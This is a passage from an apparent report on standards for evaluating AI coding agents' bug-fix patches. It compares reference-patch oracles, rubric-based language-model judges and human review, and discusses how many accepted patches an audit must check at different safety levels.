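A maintainer facing an open bug has no reference patch, so a checking method that relies on one may be useless when a team needs it, even if it works well with hindsight. Reference patches can also be faulty, as Cognition found when it audited merged changes for FrontierCode 2.0.

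Wu and colleagues suggest evaluating a checking method twice on the same tasks, once with the reference patch and once with only what was known when the issue was opened. The difference would show how much of the method's accuracy depends on hindsight. Without a reference patch, the oracle has to come from written requirements, existing behaviour that must not change, rules that hold for every program, or a maintainer.

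Some of these substitutes work fairly well. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, which looks only for crashes and memory errors and so needs no reference output. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%). But when its developers added it to the repair tool SPR, SPR correctly repaired only one more bug, because Opad could remove wrong patches but SPR still had to generate a correct one.

A standard should use reference patches to measure agents, and separately measure the checks a team would have when it needs them.

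### Language models or people as judges

Human review is the most time-consuming part of any standard. At 15 minutes per patch, a maintainer would need 125 hours to review the 500 patches from five attempts at each of 100 tasks.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, describe a much cheaper method, developed at Faros AI. An agent explores the project as it stood before the fix, without its later history, and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. The number of criteria grows with the size of the reference change: 8 plus one for every 12 changed lines, up to 60. A second model then reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, and marks each as met or not. It cannot run code or see the rest of the project. The score is

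S = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights).

A patch that misses only the second of three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1 scores 4/6, or 0.67. The list of criteria costs about $0.25 per task and each judgement about half a cent, so scoring the 500 patches would cost about $27.50.

Gerek and colleagues compared the scores with SWE-bench Verified's test results for 7,291 patches from 15 systems. When a passing and a failing patch were drawn at random from the same task, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time. Ranking the systems by the scores of their failed patches alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by test results (rank correlation 0.968).

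These results support using the method to compare agents, but not to approve individual patches. The judge ranks about one pair in six in the wrong order, and it cannot detect faults that appear only when the program runs. Correct patches that resembled the reference also scored higher than other correct patches, although the agent that wrote the criteria was given no information about the reference except its length. The judge's agreement with SWE-bench's tests also includes cases where the tests are wrong.

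Other language-model judges err in different directions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code, and more often with more elaborate prompts. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge was too lenient. It wrongly accepted 22 of 115 patches and wrongly rejected only three. Its precision of 0.65 implies that it approved about 63 patches in total. The human reviewers were also an imperfect reference, since they initially agreed unanimously on only 81 of the 115 patches. They had disagreed on 14 of the 22 patches that the judge wrongly accepted.

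A standard would have to measure the judging model's error rates on each benchmark. A practical way to do this is to have the model judge every patch and have maintainers judge a random sample, plus every patch on which the tests and the model disagree. The random sample shows how often the model accepts bad patches and how often it rejects good ones, and both rates are needed to correct the score.

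### One standard or stricter rules for dangerous software

A single standard has practical advantages over several levels of strictness. The maintainers of a common library seldom know whether a photo website or a hospital will run their code, so they would seldom know which level to meet. Several levels would also tempt companies to claim that their software belongs on the lowest.

Industries in which software can kill people have nevertheless adopted safety levels. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives the aviation limit for a function such as flight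 control as one failure in a billion hours.

Tests alone could never establish a failure rate below one in a billion hours. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would therefore take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. For this reason, aviation also requires evidence of how developers worked, including independent reviews and records that trace each requirement to the code and tests. An agent that approves its own patch would not meet the requirement for independent review.

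The same arithmetic lets a standard use one audit procedure with different thresholds. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted patches are wrong, reviewers have to audit about 60 accepted patches and find no faults. A 1% limit requires about 300 patches, and a 0.1% limit about 3,000. A 5% limit might be enough for a photo website and a 1% limit for a payment system, but a brake controller would need more assurance than any feasible audit could provide.

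For software of that last kind, a formal specification, written in mathematical language, can replace the tests as the oracle. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a system in which an engineer writes the specification and proof tools check the AI-generated program against it. The system verified all three of its case studies. The paper presents the proofs as evidence towards certification under DO-178C and similar standards, which also require checks on the tools and the specification. A proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and the bug report behind Patch H, like most bug reports, did not include one.
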